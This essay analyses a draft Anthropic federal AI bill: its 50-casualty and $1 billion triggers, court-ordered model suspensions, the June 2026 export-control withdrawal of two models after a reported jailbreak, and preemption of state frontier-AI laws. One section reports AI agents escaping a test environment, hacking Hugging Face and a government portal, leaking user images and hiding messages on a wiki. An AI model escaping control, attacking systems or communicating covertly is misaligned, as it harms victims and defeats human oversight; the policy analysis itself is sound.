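The trigger depends on the size of a possible harm and has no stated rule about its probability. Compare two models. One has a 90% chance of contributing to an attack that kills 40 people, and the other has a 1% chance of contributing to one that kills 10,000. Multiplying each probability by the number of deaths gives the expected toll:

0.90 × 40 = 36 deaths

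0.01 × 10,000 = 100 deaths

The second model is worse by this measure, and it easily passes the size test. But a judge would still have to decide whether a 1% chance is "material" and "imminent", and the definition gives no percentage. Safety engineers would consider 1% enormous for a disaster on that scale. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor core below about one in 10,000 a year.

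The first model would not meet the trigger if the toll were certain to be 40 deaths and few injuries, but real forecasts are never that exact. Suppose analysts think that the attack, if it happened, would have a one in five chance of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The chance of harm above the line is then 0.90 × 0.20, or 18%, far higher than the 1% in the other case. A competent lawyer for the Commerce Department would cite the 18% rather than the average of 40. The line is therefore less rigid than it looks for violent attacks, which usually injure many people as well as killing some.

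The $1 billion threshold is harder to interpret broadly than the casualty threshold. A cyberattack that threatens $800 million of damage and no lives would fall short of the draft's trigger, although it would have counted under SB 1047 if the target was critical infrastructure. A second attack of the same size by the same model would bring the total to $1.6 billion, but officials would have to persuade a court that the two were one incident.

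Whether an attack would reach $1 billion also depends on what counts as damage. Victims of cyberattacks often lose more from interrupted business than from broken equipment. When hackers disrupted the British retailer Marks & Spencer in 2025, the company estimated that it would lose about £300 million in profit, largely because it couldn't take online orders. The draft refers to damage to property, and a court might not include lost sales. The FRONTIER Act counts intangible property but leaves out falls in share value. Some attacks would exceed $1 billion under any of these definitions. The White House estimated that NotPetya, malicious software that Russia released in 2017, did about $10 billion in damage. But it made that estimate after the attack, and the Commerce Department would need one beforehand.

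### Did Anthropic put a price on life?

Because the trigger puts 50 casualties beside $1 billion, some readers thought Anthropic had put a price on human lives. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that critics accused the proposal of letting technology firms "dictate acceptable body counts and monetise human life".

American agencies do put a dollar value on preventing deaths when they weigh the costs and benefits of a regulation. They call it the value of a statistical life, and they derive it mainly from how much extra pay workers accept for slightly more dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 was $13.7 million. A somewhat higher value for 2026 would not change the comparison much:

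50 × $13.7 million = $685 million

$1 billion ÷ $13.7 million ≈ 73 deaths

So the draft would let the government act on a threat to 51 lives, but on a threat to property only when the damage was worth about 73 lives at the official rate. If anything, it gives life more weight than federal agencies do. The gap is wider for injuries, because the department values avoiding a "serious" injury, the third of six levels on its scale, at 10.5% of a life, or about $1.4 million. A threat of 51 such injuries would meet the trigger at an official value of only about $73 million.

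The arithmetic therefore shows that the charge of undervaluing life is wrong. The charge of deciding how many casualties are acceptable is overstated. Neely writes that a threshold for one power "is not a declaration that smaller harms are acceptable". He adds that companies tend to propose rules they can already meet. Anthropic didn't come up with these figures, but it chose to reuse them where a high number protects developers, including itself.

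### The Hugging Face incident

A real case from 2026 is a better test of the trigger than an invented one. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers to download. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes a swarm of 700 agents that hacked into Hugging Face's secure systems. OpenAI later admitted that its agents had also taken over a German wiki to use as a covert message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, and broken into a non-public Australian government portal for Medicare.

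OpenAI responded by pausing training for two weeks and adding security controls, according to ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026), a reprint of a Fortune newsletter.

The incident fits two of the draft's three causes, since the agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack. After the first breach, further breaches were foreseeable. But the reported harm is too small to meet the trigger. There are no reports of deaths or injuries. Images of 53 people leaked, which is more than the draft's threshold of 50 casualties, but a leaked image is not a serious injury. No published account puts the damage near $1 billion.

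The trigger concerns the harm a model threatens to cause, so the Commerce Department could have argued that agents able to break into Hugging Face might plant malicious code in files that thousands of businesses download, which could cause more than $1 billion in damage. But the department would have needed evidence that the agents were about to do something like that. Once OpenAI had shut them down, it would also have had trouble calling the danger imminent. On the facts made public, the trigger would probably never have been met.

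The draft's rules on containment and incident reports would presumably still have applied. The FRONTIER Act's duty to report a loss of control has no minimum level of harm. But that bill too would have required a threat to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property before the department could suspend the model. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* says of the House bill, "We can see a lot, but still only act on large events."

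The missing power made little difference in July because OpenAI stopped voluntarily. It would matter if a company refused to stop, or if a two-week pause would put it too far behind a competitor.

### Should regulators have to predict a catastrophe?

A petition on the campaign site Civic Shout asks why regulators should "have to predict a catastrophe of that magnitude before they can take preventive action". It compares AI with medicine, where no one would let drug companies decide how many patients must be harmed before a regulator steps in.

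The comparison with drug regulation is stronger than the petition makes it sound. A drug company must show that its product is safe and effective before selling it. If a problem appears later, the health secretary can immediately suspend approval over an "imminent hazard to the public health", a standard that doesn't specify a number of casualties.

Cimino's own comparisons also suggest that the trigger is too high. In the reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Cimino likened the blocking power to the way the law handles urgent workplace and chemical dangers. The federal workplace safety statute lets officials go to court over a danger that "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm", even if only one worker is at risk. The law on dangerous consumer products also has the regulator go to court and requires an imminent risk, but it sets no minimum number of victims. Anthropic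 borrowed the urgency requirement from these laws but added a casualty threshold.

One reason to treat AI models differently from a faulty ladder is that hundreds of millions of people use a general model for almost everything, rather than for one purpose. Some of them will come to harm in ways the model contributed to, as happens with cars and telephones. If a threat to one life were enough, an official who disliked a company could probably find grounds to seek a ban on any of its models. Anthropic had reason to worry about this after the government forced two of its models offline in June. Cimino wrote that such a large power "should be guarded against abuse".

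That justifies a demanding test, but not this one. The consumer product law requires the risk to be "unreasonable" as well as imminent, which is why regulators can't ban every kitchen knife. A similar word in the draft would have let a judge weigh a model's danger against its benefits and the available safeguards. A model that a company could make safe in a week would then be easier to block than one already as safe as anyone knew how to make it, even if both threatened 40 people.

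### Do other powers make up for it?

Cimino also argued that the threshold would leave companies' liability and the government's other tools in place. Both points have some force. A person injured by a model could still sue even if nobody else was hurt, and the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to guard against harms well below 50 casualties.

Liability works less well for the disasters the draft was about, because courts award damages afterwards and a company can't pay more than it has. At $13.7 million per death, a million deaths would come to $13.7 trillion, about 14 times what Anthropic was worth in June. The power to prevent harm on that scale matters far more than being able to sue over it.

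The Commerce Department showed on 12 June that it could restrict a model without a casualty or damage trigger. The Center for American Progress counts that action among several steps that together amount to a licensing regime. But the draft would also have barred other federal agencies from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. Tech Times UK cautions that this doesn't prove the government would have lost every other legal route. The more of those routes the draft closed, the more the government would have had to rely on the 50-person threshold.

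### An old compromise

Mowshowitz objects that the thresholds "were always a compromise" between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and the industry, which wanted them higher. He thinks incidents such as the one at Hugging Face have since shifted the balance of power, so there is no reason to start from that compromise.

The legislative history supports him. SB 53's threshold fell from 100 people to 50 within a year while its wording on repeated conduct grew narrower, which looks more like negotiation than a calculation of risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most pro-regulatory state bills failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law. Because SB 53 was one of the bills that passed, its threshold is good evidence of what could pass in California in 2025, but it is little help in deciding what the whole country needs after a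 summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

Keeping the old threshold has a practical advantage, because companies have already built their safety plans around it and members of Congress can adopt it without reopening a long argument. Hashim thought the autumn of 2026 was the wrong time to be so cautious, because stronger state laws were on the way and AI safety had become much more prominent since the FRONTIER Act was introduced.

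Anthropic's Cimino conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" so that the country would have the strongest possible standard, but he proposed no new figure.

A lower casualty threshold would help with attacks that threaten 20 or 30 people. It would not have covered the Hugging Face incident, where nobody was hurt, unless Congress also cut the damage threshold to a small fraction of $1 billion. To cover a case like that, a law would need a trigger based on what a model has done. Congress could, for example, allow a short suspension whenever a frontier model escapes its developer's control and the developer can't show that it has fixed the fault. Anthropic could accept such a rule without abandoning its stated purpose. Cimino said the blocking power was meant to stop a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards", which doesn't depend on a number of casualties.

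## Would the draft have made a dangerous model harder to block?

The draft would have made a dangerous model harder for the states and most federal agencies to block, because it would have taken away whatever power they had to suspend a model over catastrophic risk. The effect on the Commerce Department depends on whether its export-control powers would have survived the bill. Those powers were its fastest way to block a model, and it used them in June 2026 to force two Anthropic models offline without going to court. The bill would have given the department a slower way to block a model, which would have been its only one if it had lost the export-control powers.

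### From a warning to a court order

The process would normally start with an evaluator's warning to the Commerce Department, which would not by itself stop the model. The department would then have to prepare its own detailed case, which Hashim describes as separate from anything the evaluator had said. It would take that case to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, the only body that could order a suspension, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

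The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Rijo reports that if the department won, the court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

In the invented case of Harrow AI, whose model could plan and carry out an attack on a power grid, the evaluator sends its warning at the end of January. The department's lawyers can use the report, but they also need their own explanation of why the model is dangerous, and the department's engineers may never have tested it. Harrow can call the people who built the model to testify that the evaluator was wrong. The department would probably have no other source inside the company, so it would struggle to make a case that didn't rely on the evaluator's work.

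The phrase "without deference" changes less than it seems to. When a company sues to overturn an agency's order, the judge usually asks only whether the agency's view of the facts was reasonable, which favours the agency. Under the draft, the department would have to sue, and judges already make their own findings of fact when asked for an injunction. But in technical cases they often give extra weight to the government's experts, especially when national security is involved. A judge who had never seen an AI safety test might need those experts' help, and the draft's wording would discourage the judge from relying on it.

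The amount of proof the court demanded would matter as much. In most civil cases a party has to show that its claim is more likely true than not, though some laws require "clear and convincing evidence", which is considerably harder. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino acknowledged complaints that the draft's language "places too high a burden of proof on Commerce". In the reply that Mowshowitz reprints, he said that courts should apply "a meaningful standard" but not one so high that nobody ever uses the power, and he didn't specify which standard he meant. Under the ordinary civil standard, the department would have to show that an imminent, material risk of an attack probably existed, not that an attack was more likely than not.

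A 45-day suspension is more than twice as long as the June withdrawal, which lasted 19 days. The word "initial" implies that the court could extend it. Federal law generally lets either side appeal immediately when a judge grants or refuses an injunction, so unless the bill changed that rule, the case could move quickly to the federal appeals court in Washington.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

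In his 10 June essay, Amodei had asked for a legal power to block dangerous AI deployments and for a stronger version of President Trump's executive order on AI, with mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Anthropic had just released Fable 5, the version of its newest model meant for general use. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security holes, which made its safeguards more important. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* says somebody apparently bypassed them soon after the release, and calls the events that followed "somewhat unclear". The administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak.

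On 12 June the Commerce Department put Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, under export controls. These controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign countries, but they also restrict sharing it with foreign nationals inside the United States. A company that doesn't check its customers' citizenship can't easily tell which of them it may serve, which is probably why Anthropic blocked the models for everyone. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote that the administration had in effect forced the shutdown "without any public explanation". The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

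Anthropic called the export control on Fable unwarranted. The technology newsletter Spyglass thought the company had a point but that its complaint sounded a little like "regulation for thee, not for me". The accusation of hypocrisy is weak. Amodei had asked for a power set out in law, with tests to show which models were dangerous. Two days later, the government used a power designed for another purpose against his company, without telling the public why.

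The episode also showed how much the government could already do without an evaluator or a judge. Anthropic would have had little chance of getting the order reversed quickly in court, because the export-control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules on judicial review. A company can still challenge an order as unconstitutional, but it generally can't ask a judge to decide whether the order was reasonable.

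### Halting first and arguing afterwards

Mowshowitz thinks that in June the government used its power in a "terrible ad hoc fashion" that permanently damaged relations with American allies and trust in American technology. But he thinks the sequence was right, and that officials must be able to take down a dangerous model before the argument about it starts. He would write that power into law and let the company challenge an order quickly in court.

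His reason is that some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. If a court suspends a safe model, the company loses money and its customers lose a useful tool for a few weeks. A model that escapes its developer's control during the hearing might never come back under it, whatever the court rules.

Harrow's case gives a sense of the sums. The company earns $800 million a year, or about $2.2 million a day. Suppose that the court takes ten days to reach a decision and that the model threatens $1 billion of damage, the smallest amount that would meet the draft's trigger. Halting the model for those ten days costs Harrow about $22 million in sales. The halt is worth that price if the chance of its preventing the damage is greater than

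$22 million ÷ $1 billion = 2.2%

Harrow's customers would also lose something. If they lost ten times as much as Harrow, the total would be $242 million and the break-even chance would rise to about 24%. A halt on weak evidence can therefore be a mistake when the threatened harm is near the bottom of the range. If the threatened harm were $100 billion, a halt with the same losses would be justified at a chance of about 0.24%. Mowshowitz's argument is strongest for the largest disasters, which are also the hardest to prove in advance.

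Cimino had compared the blocking power to workplace safety law because he wanted courts to act fast in an emergency. Mowshowitz replied that this law counts against the draft. Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, a judge can issue a temporary order before the employer hears about the labor secretary's request. Such an order lasts at most five days, so the employer gets a hearing soon. Mowshowitz calls this a "take it down" plan with a fig leaf.

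The two men's positions may be closer than they seem. Federal courts can issue short emergency orders without first notifying the other side, and the draft would have sent these cases to an ordinary federal court, so the Commerce Department might have been able to ask for such an order on the day the warning arrived. But the duty to consider the harm to the developer and its users would have given a judge a reason to hear from them first. Anthropic's lawyers could have copied the sentence that provides for the workplace procedure if the company wanted it.

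Other American safety laws let officials act without going to court first. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger must order the miners out immediately, and the mine's operator can contest the order later. The FRONTIER Act is closer to this approach, since it would let the Commerce Department itself suspend a frontier model in an emergency. Another bipartisan bill, introduced in July after the attack on Hugging Face, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

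| Law or bill | Who gives the order | Must a court agree first? | Danger required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | One federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Yes | Imminent, and above 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | No | Imminent, with the same figures |
| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | Commerce Department | No | No casualty or damage figure |
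| Workplace safety law | A federal court, at the labor secretary's request | Yes, but it can act before hearing the employer | Imminent risk of death or serious physical harm |
| Mine safety law | A federal inspector | No | Imminent risk of death or serious physical harm |

### Whose harm would the judge have to weigh?

The draft told the court to consider the harm that a blocking order would cause. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that it didn't tell the court to consider the harm to the public of leaving the model in use.

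Under the usual test for an injunction, a judge weighs the likely harm to both sides and the public interest. The draft listed one half of that test. Its defenders could reply that the case already covers the other half, because the department can't win without showing that the model meets the trigger, and a judge would probably consider that finding when deciding whether to grant an injunction.

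But the trigger is a yes-or-no test. A threat to seriously injure 51 people and a threat to kill a million would both meet it, and the draft would then direct the judge to consider lost revenue and inconvenience to users without requiring the judge to consider how far the danger exceeded the threshold. A company's lawyers would add that Congress had listed the harms it wanted considered and had left out the severity of the danger on purpose, and courts often read lists that way. Calvin is right about this clause, and one more sentence in the bill would fix it.

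### The case for going to court

Cimino's main defence was the danger of abuse, and Anthropic had unusually good reason to raise it. Besides the June shutdown, the company was in a long dispute with the Pentagon. A judge in that dispute found that the administration had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

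The worry extends beyond Anthropic and any one president. During an earlier argument about whether the White House should approve models before release, a critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* called such authority "ripe for abuse no matter the administration". An official who can switch off a company's main product could use the threat alone to win a favour, such as a change in the model's answers about politics. Although Mowshowitz criticises the draft, he takes the abuse of threats seriously. A quick hearing after a shutdown would only partly solve this problem, because managers would know that a few days offline at the wrong moment could seriously harm the company.

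A rule that the government must go to court first makes such threats less credible. It might also help a blocking power survive a constitutional challenge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state system of film censorship that left cinema owners to fight a ban in court. The justices held that the censor had to go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. Nobody knows how far judges will treat AI models as speech, but if they do so at all, a power to halt a model before going to court would be more vulnerable to challenge than the one in Anthropic's draft.

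Amodei also argued in his December post, which 凤凰网 printed in full, that agencies with unlimited power to block a product don't have to follow a rigorous process and can end up more lenient in their approvals. Agencies that must justify their decisions to a court, he wrote, are often stricter in practice. He offered this as an example of a view that sounds like corporate self-interest but comes from thinking about how a law would work. He also admitted that Anthropic isn't free of bias.

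The first half of his argument has some historical support, since the Federal Aviation Administration's broad powers didn't make it strict with the Boeing 737 MAX. The agency can ground an aircraft without asking a judge, but it left the plane in service after one crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Another crashed in Ethiopia the following March, killing 157, and the agency grounded the plane only after China, the European Union and others had done so.

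That doesn't mean a court would have. The agency was slow because it didn't think a grounding was justified, and if it had also needed a judge's permission, the plane might have flown for longer. Court review can make an agency more careful about the orders it issues, but it does little when the agency never seeks one. Under the workplace safety law, if the labor secretary "arbitrarily or capriciously" fails to go to court over an imminent danger, the workers at risk can sue to make the secretary act. A similar right for evaluators or state governments would answer Amodei's concern about lenient regulators more directly than making it harder for the department to act.

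A law can also require an agency to give its reasons after it acts. A bill could let the Commerce Department suspend a model for five days, require the department to publish its evidence (with dangerous details removed), and end the suspension unless a court extended it. This would protect companies against a repeat of June much better than current law does, and the government could still act on the first day.

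### How far does Calvin's claim hold?

Calvin's broader charge was that the draft "likely makes it harder than under existing law" to get a court order blocking or restricting the development of a frontier model. Congress had never passed a law for that purpose, and the draft would have created one, but Calvin based his charge on the existing routes to such an order that the draft would have closed.

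One of them involves the states. According to Hashim, the draft, unlike the FRONTIER Act, was written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Today a state attorney general could ask a state court to restrain a dangerous model as a public nuisance, a legal theory that states have used against polluters and opioid makers. A judge might not agree to do so, but the draft would remove the option. Cimino promised to make it clearer that states could regulate a company's *capacity* to shut down a model. California could then require every developer to install an off switch, but still could not order its use.

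The draft would also have barred any other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. The FRONTIER Act, which the critics prefer, would also leave federal bodies only one way to restrict a model over catastrophic risk. But it would let the Commerce Department issue an order itself, while Anthropic's draft would have required the department to sue.

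Cimino wrote that the new power "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls". If he is right, the Commerce Department could use export controls again, as it did on 12 June, and the federal government would be no weaker than before. Two features of the law support him. Export controls belong to Commerce, so a ban on action by any *other* department may not affect them. Legally, they also restrict who may receive a technology and don't suspend the technology itself.

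A company in Anthropic's position would argue the opposite. It would say that an export control that takes a model away from every American customer is in effect a suspension, and that Congress had just set out a careful procedure for suspensions, with a judge, a high threshold of harm and a duty to consider the developer's losses. Courts often prefer a specific procedure to a general power when the two conflict, but they are also reluctant to conclude that Congress has repealed an older law without saying so. The result would depend on the final wording of the statute, and courts would give almost no weight to a statement on X by a company's lobbyist.

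Calvin was therefore right about the states, and his "likely" is fair for the federal government as a whole. His claim is less certain for the Commerce Department, which might have ended up with both tools. But under the draft, only that department could have asked for a blocking order. If a commerce secretary didn't believe in catastrophic AI risk, or didn't want to upset a company the president liked, nobody else in government could have taken an evaluator's warning to a judge.

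## Which state AI laws would the draft have overridden?

Anthropic's draft would have overridden most provisions of the three state laws that regulate frontier AI developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States would have kept their laws on children, privacy, civil rights and consumer protection, and anyone injured by a model could still have sued. The FRONTIER Act would override the same three laws, so preemption alone is a weak reason to prefer it to Anthropic's draft. But Anthropic's draft would also have stopped states from suspending a dangerous model, and it would have added less federal regulation in exchange.

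### How federal law overrides state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. A federal statute can also list the kinds of state law it overrides, as Anthropic's draft did. Even without such a list, courts sometimes find that federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law.

The federal minimum wage is a floor that states can exceed. It has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and about 30 states require employers to pay more. Federal cigarette warnings are a ceiling, because states cannot require stronger ones. In 1965 Congress wrote a health warning for cigarette packets and barred states from requiring any other statement about smoking and health on them. The warnings it wrote in 1984 were still on American packets four decades later.

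A federal floor seldom makes it impossible for a company to obey both federal and state law. If federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and New York gave them 24, a company could obey both by reporting within 24, though it would have more work and more than one regulator to satisfy. A federal ceiling would spare it that work, but the whole country would then depend on Congress having chosen the right deadline.

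### What the draft took from the states

The draft would have barred states from making their own rules for frontier developers on safety disclosure, incident reporting or outside evaluation. Hashim reported that it would also have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

According to Rijo, states would have kept their laws on children, privacy, consumer protection and how companies use AI. Stanciuc adds civil rights laws. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the text also preserved whistleblower laws and liability under the common law, the judge-made rules that let people sue for negligence. A hospital that used Claude to decide which patients to see first would still have had to obey state laws on discrimination and medical privacy.

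Some laws would fall into both categories. Suppose a state required chatbot developers to test whether their models encourage teenagers to harm themselves, and to publish the results. That would be both a child-safety law and a safety-disclosure rule. Cimino wrote that where there was ambiguity, the language "favors state powers". Resolving ambiguity that way would probably save the self-harm law, and it is one of the better features of the clause.

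Other preemption proposals try to protect state laws that are "generally applicable", meaning roughly that they don't single out AI. Just Security, an online law journal, suggests that this phrase comes from constitutional doctrines such as the one on religious freedom, where it serves a different purpose. It warns that courts may interpret the phrase in ways Congress didn't expect. A list of protected subjects, like Anthropic's, is easier to apply, but it doesn't protect laws on subjects the drafters forgot to include.

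Despite the promise to preserve common-law liability, the draft preserved only part of it. When a court finds a company's conduct unlawful, it can make the company pay damages or issue an injunction ordering it to stop. The draft would have kept damages but barred injunctions that suspend a model over catastrophic risk.

Even the right to damages might have been less secure than it looked. The federal car-safety statute says that meeting a federal standard doesn't exempt anyone from common-law liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court still threw out a lawsuit over a missing airbag, because the claim conflicted with a federal policy of letting manufacturers phase in different safety devices. An AI company could make a similar argument if it had passed every evaluation that federal law required. Congress could make that argument much harder to win by stating that the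 federal rules are only minimums.

### What would remain of the three state laws

| Duty | Where it appears | Under Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | SB 53, RAISE Act | Overridden |
| Report safety incidents to the state | SB 53, RAISE Act | Overridden |
| Hire outside auditors | SB 315 | Overridden |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | SB 53 | Probably overridden |
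| Protect whistleblowers | SB 53 | Kept |
| Pay damages for negligence | State liability law | Kept |

California's SB 53 would have lost its main provisions. Large developers would no longer have had to publish a safety framework or transparency report, or notify the state of critical incidents. The draft's effect on the confidential summaries of internal risk assessments that they send to the state's Office of Emergency Services is less clear. Stanciuc describes the first of the three subjects as "public disclosure", which may not cover confidential documents. Under a rule that resolves doubts in favour of the states, California could have argued for keeping this requirement.

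The whistleblower section would have survived. It protects employees who work on catastrophic risks at large developers from being punished for reporting a serious danger, and it requires those companies to have an anonymous internal channel for such reports. That matters because an employee could still have told the state attorney general about a danger that the company's chosen evaluator had missed. But California could no longer have required the company to explain itself, and couldn't have suspended the model.

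California can currently fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. Anthropic's draft did not settle the size of the federal fines that would replace these, so nobody could tell whether they would be larger or smaller.

**New York.** The amended RAISE Act resembles SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, compared with 15 days under SB 53. It also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish annual reports. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. If Congress had passed the draft early in 2027, the office would have lost most of its work soon after opening.

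**Illinois.** Amodei considers the Illinois law the strongest in the country. It requires developers to have outside audits, which the draft would have replaced with its own assessments. One advantage of the federal version was that evaluators' warnings would have gone to the Commerce Department, which is better equipped than any Illinois agency to act on them.

On paper, the Illinois rules are stricter than Anthropic's draft about who may do the work. Bullock had criticised their undefined requirement of "demonstrated competence", but a court could define the phrase, or the legislature could replace it with a better one. Anthropic's draft would have removed that weak standard and let evaluators certify themselves.

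The draft would have extended regulation in some respects. Its computing threshold was lower than the one in California's SB 53, so companies with no obligations under that law, such as the hypothetical Harrow AI, would have had to publish plans and report incidents.

### An off switch in California

California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order that set 16 November 2026 as the deadline for a study of a "kill switch" for frontier models, according to the trade site where Rijo writes. The draft wouldn't have affected the study, which imposes nothing on companies, but the clause might have applied to any law that followed.

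Such a law might contain several duties, and the draft would have treated them differently. A requirement to build the switch had a reasonable chance of surviving, because it is an engineering rule and not obviously about disclosure, incident reports or evaluation. If the law also required companies to publish test results for the switch, or to have an outsider check it, those duties would probably have been overridden. The draft would have barred California from ordering a company to *use* the switch because of a catastrophic risk.

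Cimino's promised revision on shutdown capacity would protect the engineering rule, but without the power to demand proof, California would have to take a company's word that its shutdown switch worked or wait for a federal evaluator to examine it. A useful revision would let states require tests of any safety equipment they can order companies to install.

### The House bill and its June version

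The FRONTIER Act came from a larger House draft of June 2026 that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. The freeze had already caused "significant pushback" for its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The June draft would have stopped states from regulating the "development" of AI models, meaning how companies build them, but left states mostly free to regulate their use. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the law firm DLA Piper, notes that the draft spared rules on deployed systems and laws of general application but could have overridden the three state laws on frontier developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the frontier provisions as the most important part of the draft for many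 companies.

The freeze also covered laws that don't address catastrophic risk. Trahan's office told the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*) that it would have overridden a California law requiring AI companies to publish summaries of their training data. Artists and publishers care about that law because it can help them find out whether a company has used their work. Anthropic's clause was narrower than the June draft on this point, since it covered *safety* disclosure and would probably have left the training-data law in place.

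But the June freeze would have expired after three years, and states could then have legislated again unless companies persuaded Congress to renew it. Hashim writes that under Anthropic's draft, stronger rules could come only from Congress, which implies that its preemption had no end date. Critics would therefore have needed a new law. Congress fails to pass most bills, so the side that needs one passed is at a serious disadvantage.

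Bullock otherwise admired the June draft, but he thought its preemption so sweeping, even with an end date, that he judged the draft "net-negative as written". Hashim says the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's text treat preemption in much the same way, since both override the three frontier laws and leave child safety laws in place, except that Anthropic's text also bars states from suspending a model.

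### The opposition to preemption

Preemption divides both parties, which is one reason Congress hasn't passed it. President Trump had urged Congress to override state AI rules. An early draft of his executive order on the subject, reproduced in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, named California's SB 53, called it "complex and burdensome" and dismissed the fear of catastrophe behind it as speculation.

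Democrats mostly object that Congress would take away working protections before showing it could supply better ones. The White House added to their worry by doubting any approach that puts strict requirements on companies, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported. Democrats who accept preemption in return for strict federal rules need the other side to agree to those rules.

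The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American labour unions, has opposed federal efforts to block state AI laws since 2025, partly because unions look to the states for limits on automated hiring, firing and surveillance at work. This is a strong objection to a general ban on state AI laws, but a weaker one to Anthropic's draft, which would have left the regulation of employers' use of AI to the states.

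Several Republican governors have also fought preemption. Ron DeSantis of Florida called an attempt in late 2025 "a subsidy to Big Tech" and said it would prevent states from protecting children. Some conservatives in Congress agree, including Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, who called preemption a "non-starter" in June, according to the Washington Examiner. Attorneys general from both parties have opposed letting the Federal Communications Commission override state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes. Leaving child safety to the states addresses part of this opposition, but not the objections of people who think Congress shouldn't overrule their state at all.

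### One national standard, or laws that states can strengthen?

A single federal standard has advantages. CSIS describes the states as laboratories whose experiments could guide a federal framework, with a lower compliance burden for companies. Developers also can't sensibly train a separate frontier model for each state, so one large state can end up setting policy for people who have no vote there. And only the federal government has the classified intelligence needed to judge some of the most serious risks, such as whether a foreign group is trying to steal a model's weights.

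The argument that state AI laws burden companies is weaker for the existing frontier laws than for AI laws in general. If one of a company's agents escapes on 1 March and the company recognises the problem that day, it must report to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March. It can write one careful report for New York and adapt it for California, which is not a heavy burden for a business with more than $500 million in revenue. The burden would grow if ten states each required audits to a different standard, and Massachusetts has already considered requiring an audit every four months.

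California's SB 53 also offers a way to avoid duplicate reports without preemption. It lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own, if the federal rule is equivalent or stricter. Other states could copy that provision. A company would then file one report, and the state rule could come back into use if Congress later weakened the federal one.

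The strongest argument against a permanent ceiling is that AI changes quickly. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year, beginning in 2027, and recommend updates. State legislatures can act on such recommendations within months. Amodei's account of Anthropic's work in the states supports the critics' case. In his December post, which 凤凰网 printed in full, he wrote that the passage of SB 53 had made it possible to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. A federal ceiling set at the level of SB 53 in 2025 would have prevented that progress.

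A ceiling can be reasonable if a federal agency can raise it, but the draft denied the Commerce Department that power, which would have increased the need for state regulation.

Before the draft existed, Bullock (2025) argued in *AI Federalism* that Congress shouldn't try to divide authority over AI between the states and Washington all at once, calling it a complex problem that "can't be resolved in a single stroke". Congress could start by overriding state law only where it has written a specific federal duty, and widen the override if conflicts between states became a real problem. This would be slower than a general settlement, but mistakes would be easier to correct.

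### Cimino's defence

Cimino said Anthropic had insisted since 2024 that a federal law should override state laws only if it was strong. He wrote that any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and that the country should get a stronger and broader policy in return than the states could achieve individually. He defended common federal standards for incident reporting and public disclosure of testing in the reply that Mowshowitz reprints.

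Cimino compared the draft with the Atomic Energy Act and with federal rules on high-risk medical devices, both of which restrict the states. The comparisons are useful, but they hurt his case, because in both industries the states gave way to a regulator with strong powers. A nuclear plant needs a federal licence to operate, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can write new safety rules and order a plant to shut down. The maker of a high-risk device, such as a pacemaker, generally needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration before selling it. Under Anthropic's draft, the states would have given way to a Commerce Department that couldn't license models, set standards for evaluators or halt a model without a judge.

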